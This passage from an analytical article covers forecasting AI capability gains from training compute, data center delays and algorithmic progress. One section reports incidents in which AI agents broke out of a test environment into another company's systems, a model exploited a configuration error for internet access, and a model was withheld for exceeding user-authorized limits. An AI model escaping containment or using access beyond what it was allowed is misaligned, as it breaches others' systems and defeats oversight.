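| Microsoft Fayetteville | March (borderline) | at most 676 MW | at most 0.88 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 676 MW | 0.88 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1.07 GW |

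Three of the five had passed the mark, though not necessarily in the expected month, and Prometheus was close. The 1.3 is only a typical ratio. Epoch AI had also looked at images and permits for these sites, so a forecaster relying on press releases should expect to do worse.

Cancellations have become more common since Sightline counted nine. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) cites Heatmap Pro data showing that developers canceled at least $260 billion of American data center projects in 2026 after local opposition, about half of it between July and September. Heatmap says proposals are most likely to fail early, which fits the SemiAnalysis view that most canceled projects were never close to opening.

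Late projects also cause double counting, because they reappear in the next year's list. Developers in the Moscow region had announced 199 MW of data center capacity for 2026 and will deliver about 66 MW, according to Vedomosti's *Рынок ЦОДов корректирует сроки ввода новых мощностей* (2026). They have announced more than 160 MW for 2027, but around 80% of that is capacity postponed from 2026. Adding the two years' announcements gives about 360 MW, though the separate projects total only about 230 MW. The Moscow market is tiny by American standards, but the same thing can happen with any list that keeps last year's entries.

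### Finished and running work can stop too

The upper stages of the ladder look less safe now than they did at the start of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that run restarted on 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company also paused its higher-risk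 training environments for several weeks over the summer.

The two OpenAI pauses add up to 25 days. If they had stopped all progress, they would have reduced gains by about 1 ECI point, at the trend rate of 14 points a year. The actual loss is unknown. Smaller runs continued in August, which would have limited the loss, but the largest run waited longer than two weeks, and OpenAI attributed "great cost and delays to frontier research" to its new security standards. Forecasters could not have foreseen these pauses and delays from satellite images.

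A finished model can also go unreleased. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within the limits users had authorized. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes. The newer model probably includes most of the older one's improvements, so a forecaster who had listed each as a separate gain over GPT-6 Astra would have counted most of those improvements twice.

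#### The best public model and the best internal one

In September, GPT-6.1 Astra was a committed gain in a forecast of the best public model, because it existed and was waiting for release. In a forecast of OpenAI's best internal model, its score belonged in the starting level rather than in future gains, because OpenAI already had the model. Adding the planned release would have counted it twice, and shelving the release did not lower the starting level.

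The usual wait between training and release needs no adjustment. The ECI trend dates models by their release, so if every model waits three months, the public line runs three months behind internal capability and rises just as fast. Only a change in the wait is a surprise. If it grew from three months to five, the best public score on a given date would be about 2.3 points lower than expected, and growth would then continue at the old rate. That is slightly more than the 2 points at stake in the 8× run. (The effect is smaller if another company releases an equally good model in the meantime.)

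"Public" also needs a definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a release to a limited set of organizations first and to paying customers over the following days. The choice between those dates hardly matters when they are days apart, but it would matter if companies limited their best models to selected customers for months.

### The 8× run with a 60% chance

Suppose the company in the running example is still building the cluster for its 8× run. Going by Sightline's count for 2025, the site has about a 75% chance of opening on time. If it does, the forecaster gives the company an 80% chance of finishing the run and releasing the model within the year, so the overall chance is about 60%. A forecaster interested only in the best internal model would leave out the release and use a somewhat higher figure. If the plan fails, the company trains on the chips it has, and compute grows 3×.

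With k at about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 8× run would put the year's gain 2.0 points above the trend, and 3× growth would put it 2.2 points below. The expected surprise is 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 2.2, or about 0.3 points, so the forecast rises from 14 to 14.3 instead of 16.

The forecaster has to average the points, not the multiples. The weighted average of 8× and 3× is 6×, which would make the surprise worth 0.8 points. That is too much, because going from 3× to 4× adds more capability than going from 7× to 8×. Averaging on the log scale gives about 5.4×, which is the "expected" growth to use in the surprise rule.

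The result is sensitive to the probability. At 90%, the surprise adds 1.6 points to the forecast, and at 52% it adds nothing. At 30%, the forecast falls 0.9 points below the trend because growth of only 3× is then the more likely outcome.

The 60% applies only to the announced run. The 5× in the trend comes from runs that companies completed, so it already includes the usual delays, and discounting it too would count them twice.

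The ECI forecast also depends on the chance that at least one company succeeds, because the trend follows the best model from any company. If three companies each had an independent 60% chance of completing an 8× run, that chance would be 94%, and the surprise would be 1.8 points. The real chance should be lower, because the companies would be competing for the same electricians, transformers and gas turbines, and a shortage could delay all three sites.

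## From announced hardware to the compute of a training run

The running example starts with a run with 8× the compute of the last one, but companies rarely announce that figure. They announce gigawatts, billions of dollars or chip counts, and a forecaster has to work out the training compute from those.

### From power to operations

Money is the hardest of these to convert. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But an announced sum may be a construction budget, a year's rent or a commitment spread over many years, and the same sum buys a different number of chips in each case.

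Power is a better starting point. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a server with Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chips of 2023 and 2024, draws 1,275 watts per chip. Networking and other equipment add about 14%, bringing the total to roughly 1,450 watts per chip, so 100,000 H100s need about 145 MW. If the announced 145 MW also has to cover cooling, the site can power only about 77,000.

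The computing capacity that a given amount of power supports also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which would run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to match 2.3 million H100s. Using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. Because chips improve, growth in power understates growth in computing capacity. OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing capacity grew about 17-fold.

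The rest of the conversion is one multiplication:

**training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds × share of the chips given to the run**

An H100 can do at most 9.89×10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers. A training run achieves only a fraction of that peak, called its utilization, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If 100,000 H100s work on one run for two months (5.26 million seconds) at 30% utilization, they perform about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly eight times the estimate for GPT-4.

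Outsiders seldom know all of these factors. In the table below, each row adds one more source of uncertainty to the rows above it.

| Uncertain factor | Low | High | Training compute so far (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s that 145 MW can run | 84,000 | 114,000 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Utilization | 15% | 35% | 0.7–2.1 |
| Length of the run | 45 days | 82 days | 0.5–2.8 |
| Share of the chips on the run | half | all | 0.24–2.8 |
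| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 0.24–5.6 |

The first row reflects Epoch AI's uncertainty about the extra equipment. The utilization range comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which uses it for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, so a well-run H100 cluster may achieve higher utilization. The range for run length has the same spread as Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5, where the high figure is 1.8 times the low one. The range for the share is only an illustration. The last row covers training with 8-bit numbers, which on paper doubles the number of operations an H100 can do per second.

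The top of the final range is 23 times the bottom, but the five errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, a more realistic range is about 0.6 to 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP. At 10 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, even that fourfold range corresponds to a difference of about 6 points, while the entire surprise from the 8× run was only 2.

The surprise rule uses the ratio of two runs' compute, which is easier to estimate than either amount. If the forecaster guesses 30% utilization for both runs and the true figure is 20% for both, the ratio is still right.

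This cancellation fails when the kind of training changes. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for it in one part of their article and 1–10% in another. A company that switches half its training time to reinforcement learning could perform far fewer operations with the same chips over the same number of months.

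### How a company divides its chips

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI attributes $5 billion of that to R&D and $1.8 billion to serving users. The final training runs of released models cost about $0.5 billion, or 7% of the total. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

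This split does not seem unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu looked at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

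A run's share of a year's compute is also a poor guide to how many chips it occupies while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI's stock grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to nearly 390,000 over that year, so it had around 200,000 at mid-year if the stock grew at a steady percentage rate. The run would then have used between a fifth and a half of the company's chips. Applying the 7% to the number of chips would greatly underestimate the size of the run.

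Serving users may absorb much of the growth in the stock of chips. OpenAI's cloud spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, to $16.3 billion, while its R&D compute spending rose only about 1.8-fold, to a projected $9 billion. Training runs also have to share the remaining compute with experiments. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that by 2027 a leading company would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. The projection assumes that AI does much of the research, so it is weak evidence about years in which AI does not.

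A forecaster cannot use the largest site as an upper limit on a training run's compute either. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company had to train it across several.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February of that year. OpenAI had historically used around 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out. A forecaster who looked at OpenAI's growing stock of chips in early 2025 would have had little reason to doubt that the pattern would hold.

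Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in which stage of training benefited most from extra compute. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which they learn to predict text, as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use more post-training compute effectively. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a company cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one trained with the new methods using $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

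The saving let OpenAI use less compute, but the company could instead have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Post-training requires good practice problems, which people have to design, and many test runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a small one.

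Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A forecaster who tracked only the final training runs would have seen compute fall, even though OpenAI's total R&D compute grew.

Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. By one estimate, companies could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then require much more total compute. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. So in September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of text or practice problems prevented it.

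The prediction seems to have been right. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said they were Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. OpenAI may have meant that the run was its largest by number of chips, but these chips are so much faster than earlier ones that it probably also used more operations.

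A public chip count leaves the training compute uncertain because the run's length and the chips' utilization have to be assumed. If OpenAI used 100,000 GB200s at 30% utilization for as long as it trained GPT-4.5, the run took between 6×10²⁶ and 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP. Published estimates could not resolve this uncertainty in May 2026, when Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted that data were limited for closed frontier models after early 2025.

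If Astra's training run had the same length and utilization as GPT-4.5's, it would have used 2.5 to 6 times as much compute. The releases were about 18 months apart, and growth of 5× a year would have given an 11× increase in that time. OpenAI's largest run may therefore have fallen behind the old trend. But if it lasted twice as long as GPT-4.5's, the ratio would be 5 to 13, and it might have kept up. The 100,000 GB200s were equivalent to only about 15% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, probably a smaller share than GPT-4.5 used of the company's capacity at the time.

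### How long a run can last

Companies have increased training compute partly by training models for longer. In a sample of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 1.3× to 1.5×. It attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. That share looks high, because 1.4× a year is only about a fifth of a 5× annual trend in training compute on a log scale.

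This source of growth has a limit. Suppose a company wants a model finished by a fixed date. A longer run performs more operations, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is 3× a year and that chips give 1.35× as much computing per dollar each year, which together make about 4.05×. In the simplest case, where a run keeps the chips and methods it started with, a run of *T* years produces effective compute in proportion to:

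***T* × 4.05⁻ᵀ**

This is largest when *T* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years, the 8.6 months that Epoch AI reports. Epoch's 90% interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If methods improve 6× a year instead of 3×, the best length falls below six months.

The curve is also fairly flat near its peak. By the same formula, a six-month run gets 94% of the maximum effective compute and a three-month run gets 67%. Going from three months to six doubles the operations but raises effective compute by only about 40%, so companies may stop lengthening runs well before they reach nine months.

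If the past trend continues, Epoch AI expects run length to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If length then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, a 5× trend in training compute would fall to about 3.6×. In the running example, that would cut the yearly gain by 1.5 points. Companies could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over more sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

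### The growth already in the trend

A forecaster who knew the next run's compute exactly would still need an estimate of the embedded growth, which varies with the years and models it covers. Epoch AI has published several rates. The last column shows the result of applying each one to the running example, with compute still accounting for 7 of the 14 points a year.

| Models and period | Compute growth per year | Added by the 8× run |
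|---|---|---|
| Largest AI models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 1.7 points |
| Largest language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 2.0 points |
| Largest AI models, 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.1 points |
| The same, with two AlphaGo systems included | 3.3× | 5.2 points |

The two AlphaGo systems, which learned to play the board game Go, used exceptional amounts of compute for 2017. Including them raises the starting level, so later growth looks slower. A forecaster who mistakenly uses the row that includes them can therefore get a value for a future language model's training run that is more than double the value in the 5× case.

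If the trend in compute is 3× a year, the surprise from the 8× run grows from 0.20 to 0.43, because the trend now accounts for less of the increase. The value of a tenfold increase in compute also rises, from 10 points to nearly 15, because the same 7 points a year are now attributed to a smaller increase in compute. The run therefore adds 6.2 points, the product of the two, and the forecast for the year becomes about 20 instead of 16.

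The growth rate assumed in the trend can even determine whether a run raises or lowers the forecast. Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. Suppose OpenAI uses all of them a year after Astra for a run with 4× its compute. This run lowers the forecast by 1 point if the trend includes compute growth of 5× a year, but raises it by 1.8 points if the trend includes growth of 3× a year.

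The 5× in the running example is hard to defend as more than a placeholder. It comes from a period that ends in May 2024, before the ECI trend of 14 points a year begins. It also describes the largest models, while the ECI trend follows the best ones, which were often different. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than about 1.6× a year.

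If training compute grew at that rate, 1.55× a year, and still produced half of the 14 points, the rule gives an absurd 26 points for the 8× run. If a tenfold increase is instead worth 10 points, as before, the run adds 7, but compute then accounts for only about 2 of the 14 points a year. Growth that slow is hard to reconcile with the assumption that larger training runs produced half the gain.

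## Dividing past gains between compute, algorithms and data

In the running example, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 10 ECI points. That value of k depends on the assumption that larger training runs produced half of the trend's 14 points a year. The cleanest test of this assumption would be to train GPT-4 again with ten times the compute and the same methods, but outsiders cannot do that. They have to rely on the models that companies built, in which compute, algorithms and data mostly improved together. Most studies therefore estimate algorithmic progress, which usually includes better data, and attribute the rest of the gain to compute.

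### Lines and equations

One way to measure the rate of algorithmic progress is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and take the slope of their compute plotted against release date. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, does this for models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The slope differed by capability level, with a median of 16× a year and an average, using subjective weights, of about 60×.

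Each line has only a few models on it, so a single release can change its slope. A survey in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter gives an example of how badly the method can fail. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in compute every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

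The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months (about 3× a year), while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000× a year).

The other approach fits one equation to all the models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the year. It counts any improvement that size and data do not explain as algorithmic progress. It estimated this progress at about 3× a year for 2012–2023, though a later calculation with updated data gave a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×.

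This equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that labs differ, and that they choose the size of a run knowing how good their methods are. A lab with excellent methods may release the leading model after a modest run, while a rival needs a huge run to keep up. In the data, the huge run appears to achieve little, so fitting the equation attributes gains from scale to the passage of time. If the labs with the best methods also do the largest runs, the error goes the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

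Whitfill has one piece of evidence on the size of the 2024 study's error. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for how quickly prediction error falls as training data grows, while the study's exponent was about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would reduce 3× a year to 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The Epoch AI survey, whose writer had worked on the 2024 study, called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

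Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid part of this problem by estimating the value of compute only among models with the same training recipe. They had enough data for three families of four Meta Llama models each. Algorithms and data quality stay the same within a family, so the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute directly estimates k. They then used k to subtract the contribution of compute from the improvement in leading models. The remainder gave algorithmic progress of about 6× a year, but the range across the families was 1× to 50×.

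### What the spread does to k

The survey writer's own guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. These estimates differ enormously, but k depends only on their logarithms. If an increase in effective compute is worth the same whether it comes from more chips or better methods, then:

**k = trend gain ÷ (log₁₀ of compute growth + log₁₀ of algorithmic progress)**

The table applies this to the running example, with a trend of 14 points a year and compute growth of 5×.

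| Estimate | What it covers | Algorithmic progress per year | k | Added by the 8× run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study with Whitfill's ninefold correction | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.13× | 18.6 | 3.8 points |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 11.9 | 2.4 points |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6× (1–50×) | 9.5 (20–5.8) | 1.9 points (4.1–1.2) |
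| Writer of the Epoch AI survey | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | 8.2 (14–5.8) | 1.7 points (2.9–1.2) |
| MIRI | Catch-up to levels already reached, including post-training | 16–60× | 7.4–5.7 | 1.5–1.2 points |

The central estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about 50, but the resulting values of k differ by a factor of only about 3. The last row is the least suitable for the surprise rule because it measures how much less compute later models need to match an existing capability, whereas the ECI trend follows the best model at each date.

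The Llama families also give k without any assumption about the trend. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), with a range of 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families. The ECI is a rescaled version of this measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the original scale and 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. That makes k about 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, with a range of 6.6 to 11.

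This is close to the 10 in the running example, which is reassuring, but twelve Llama models are a small sample. They are also older and had no reasoning training, so the figure may not hold for a run like GPT-6 Astra's. The low end comes from Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result because they cannot explain it.

A directly measured k also makes it easier to reconcile the trend with the slow growth in compute among the best models after GPT-4. If training compute grew only 1.55× a year and k is 9.2, algorithms and data would have to improve efficiency about 21× a year to sustain the trend, which is fast but within the survey writer's interval. If compute grew 5× a year, they would have to improve it only about 6.7×. A forecaster cannot tell which combination is right from scores and dates alone. The 8× run adds 6.6 points in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so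 uncertainty about how fast compute was growing matters more here than the disagreement over k.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption with two language model designs: the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of nearly all current models, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before it.

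The researchers trained small LSTMs and Transformers, with at most 29 million parameters, on web text and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at around 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. An innovation is scale-dependent if its advantage changes with the size of the training run, as the Transformer's did here.

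Gundlach and colleagues found that undoing four of the later refinements to the Transformer at once made it only 1.33 times less efficient, and the difference hardly changed with scale. Undoing them one at a time and multiplying the losses gave an estimate of 3.43 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Multiplying the gains from separate experiments is therefore likely to count some of them twice.

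They found one other strongly scale-dependent change, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. They estimate that all the gains between 2012 and 2023 total 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, and that these two changes account for 89% of that on a log scale. The 2024 study estimated 22,000× over the same period.

Part of what looks like a steady flow of new algorithms may be an old innovation becoming more valuable as training runs grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method measures tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018, even though nobody has improved an algorithm in that time.

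*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, estimates how large this effect might be. It recalculates the paper's figure of 21,400× for efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain falls to 155×, so efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the remaining gain comes from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

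*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method of estimating algorithmic progress to that of economists, who measure productivity as the growth that measured inputs do not explain. In the paper's extreme example, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. As long as *A* is larger than *T*, capability equals *T*², so ten times the compute gives a hundredfold gain. The usual method divides this gain by the growth in compute and credits the remaining tenfold to algorithms, even though the whole gain came from compute.

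For the surprise rule, this suggests that the values of k in the table may be too low. Some of the points they attribute to algorithms would arrive faster if runs grew faster, and would not arrive at all if runs stopped growing. (Some forecasters go further and let all algorithmic progress follow compute.)

However, the yearly rate is extrapolated from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs of up to about 10²³, a million times as large. The paper's current revision gives the Transformer a 7.9× advantage at the smaller scale and lowers its estimate of the total gain by 2023 to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction moves that total to 485× or 35,860×, equivalent to 1.75× or 2.6× a year. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might reduce the Transformer's advantage.

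The paper could also understate how much savings depend on scale. It credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a fixed saving of 2×. Forethought cites two other studies in which the saving grows with scale, though they disagree about its size, with one finding 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Dividing a gain that needed both

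Scale dependence also means that there is no single correct way to divide the gains between compute and algorithms. The small experiments can show why without extrapolation. If a lab starts with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and ends with a Transformer trained with 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, its compute has grown 30×. An LSTM would need 26 times the Transformer's compute to match it, so the total gain is 30 × 26, or 780×, in LSTM-equivalent compute.

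| Order of the changes | Credit to the Transformer | Credit to compute | Algorithms' share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch design, then add compute | 6.3× | 124× | 28% |
| Add compute, then switch design | 26× | 30× | 49% |

In both rows the two credits multiply to 780×. Each credit differs between the rows by a factor of 4.1, which is how much the Transformer's advantage grew between the two scales. The lab gets this factor only by making both changes, and whichever change comes second receives the credit. Multiplying the larger credit for each change, 26× and 124×, would count this factor twice and give a total of more than 3,200×.

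The Shapley method averages each factor's credit over all the orders in which the changes could be made. With two changes, this gives algorithms about 38% of the gain and compute 62%. The shares add up to the whole gain and do not depend on an arbitrary choice of order, so this is a reasonable way to report past gains.

The Shapley share is a worse guide to k. Labs have already switched to the Transformer, so a forecaster needs the value of more compute with that design in place. In the first row, which gives that value, 30 times the compute was worth 124× on the LSTM scale. The Shapley share would make it worth only 61×, which would put k about 15% too low. The share also can't show whether researchers would have developed the Transformer if compute had not been growing.

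### Better data and distillation

The 2024 study's figure of 3× a year includes improvements in data as well as algorithms. The Epoch AI survey, following an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, suggests that better data may account for most of the progress in efficiency. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web text, but developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay experts to write more. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. For recent gains that came without much growth in training compute, the survey also suggests that better data is a more likely explanation than scale dependence.

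*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The post attributes the roughly 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), software better suited to the hardware (2.5×) and better data (8×). These factors are guesses, and the author has no experience of training language models. If the guesses are about right, data contributed more than learning algorithms.

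In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Leaving out the larger model's compute makes this look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation lets developers match existing capabilities with less compute but usually does little to raise the best score, so it increases MIRI's catch-up rate much more than the rate relevant to the ECI trend. Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled, although labs often do not disclose distillation. Including those models changed the estimate only from 6× to about 5×.

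Gains from software that keeps chips busy can also be counted twice. In an example from the same post on algorithmic progress, a lab buys more chips, and their utilization falls from 60% to 40% because they wait longer for each other. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%. The lab might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by 60% utilization has already included that gain in training compute, and should not also add it to algorithmic progress.

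### Compute outside the final run

The k in the surprise rule leaves out the compute needed to test new methods. These tests sometimes have to be large, because many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms therefore depended on growth in R&D compute.

Post-training is even harder to include, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold saving in pre-training compute to the first reasoning models. With k at 10, that saving would equal 10 ECI points, or most of a year's trend, if it held on all benchmarks. The gain would happen only once unless researchers kept finding others like it. Estimates that leave post-training out can be misleading. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute.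 Forethought expects the benefit of reinforcement learning to grow with scale, but nobody has measured that benefit as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. An equation that includes only training compute attributes the resulting gain to algorithms, even when much of it comes from longer answers. When a model has scores from several test settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest. A company can therefore raise a model's measured capability without further training by offering a setting that uses more compute per answer.

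Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents a test to the model and manages its working memory. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models.

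If a forecaster added the 99.9% to a series of scores from the standard harness, the 37-point difference would look like a result of Astra's training run, and the estimate of k would be too high. The ECI is somewhat exposed to this problem because many of its scores come from outside testers who do not all use the same software. To estimate k, a forecaster should compare models tested with the same harness and a similar amount of compute per answer. The trend already includes any steady improvement in those conditions.

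## Replacing the trend's assumed compute with the planned compute

The surprise rule requires a value for k, which depends on how much of the past gain came from larger training runs. A forecaster can avoid estimating that share by assuming that better algorithms also come from compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The forecaster then replaces the compute growth that the trend assumes with the planned growth.

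Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for METR's time horizon with one formula:

**future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth**

Growth here is on a log scale, so it can be counted in doublings per year, and compute means R&D compute.

### Why the horizon would follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues first assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their growth rates on a log scale add up:

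**horizon growth = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)**

Here γ is the number of doublings in the horizon that one doubling of effective compute brings.

The next step uses a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. More compute for experiments speeds up progress, but past progress slows it because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles where the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time this takes because they estimate that, at today's growth in compute, half of the adjustment happens within months.

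Finally, they assume that training runs and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, so that both grow at the same rate as the total:

**horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute**

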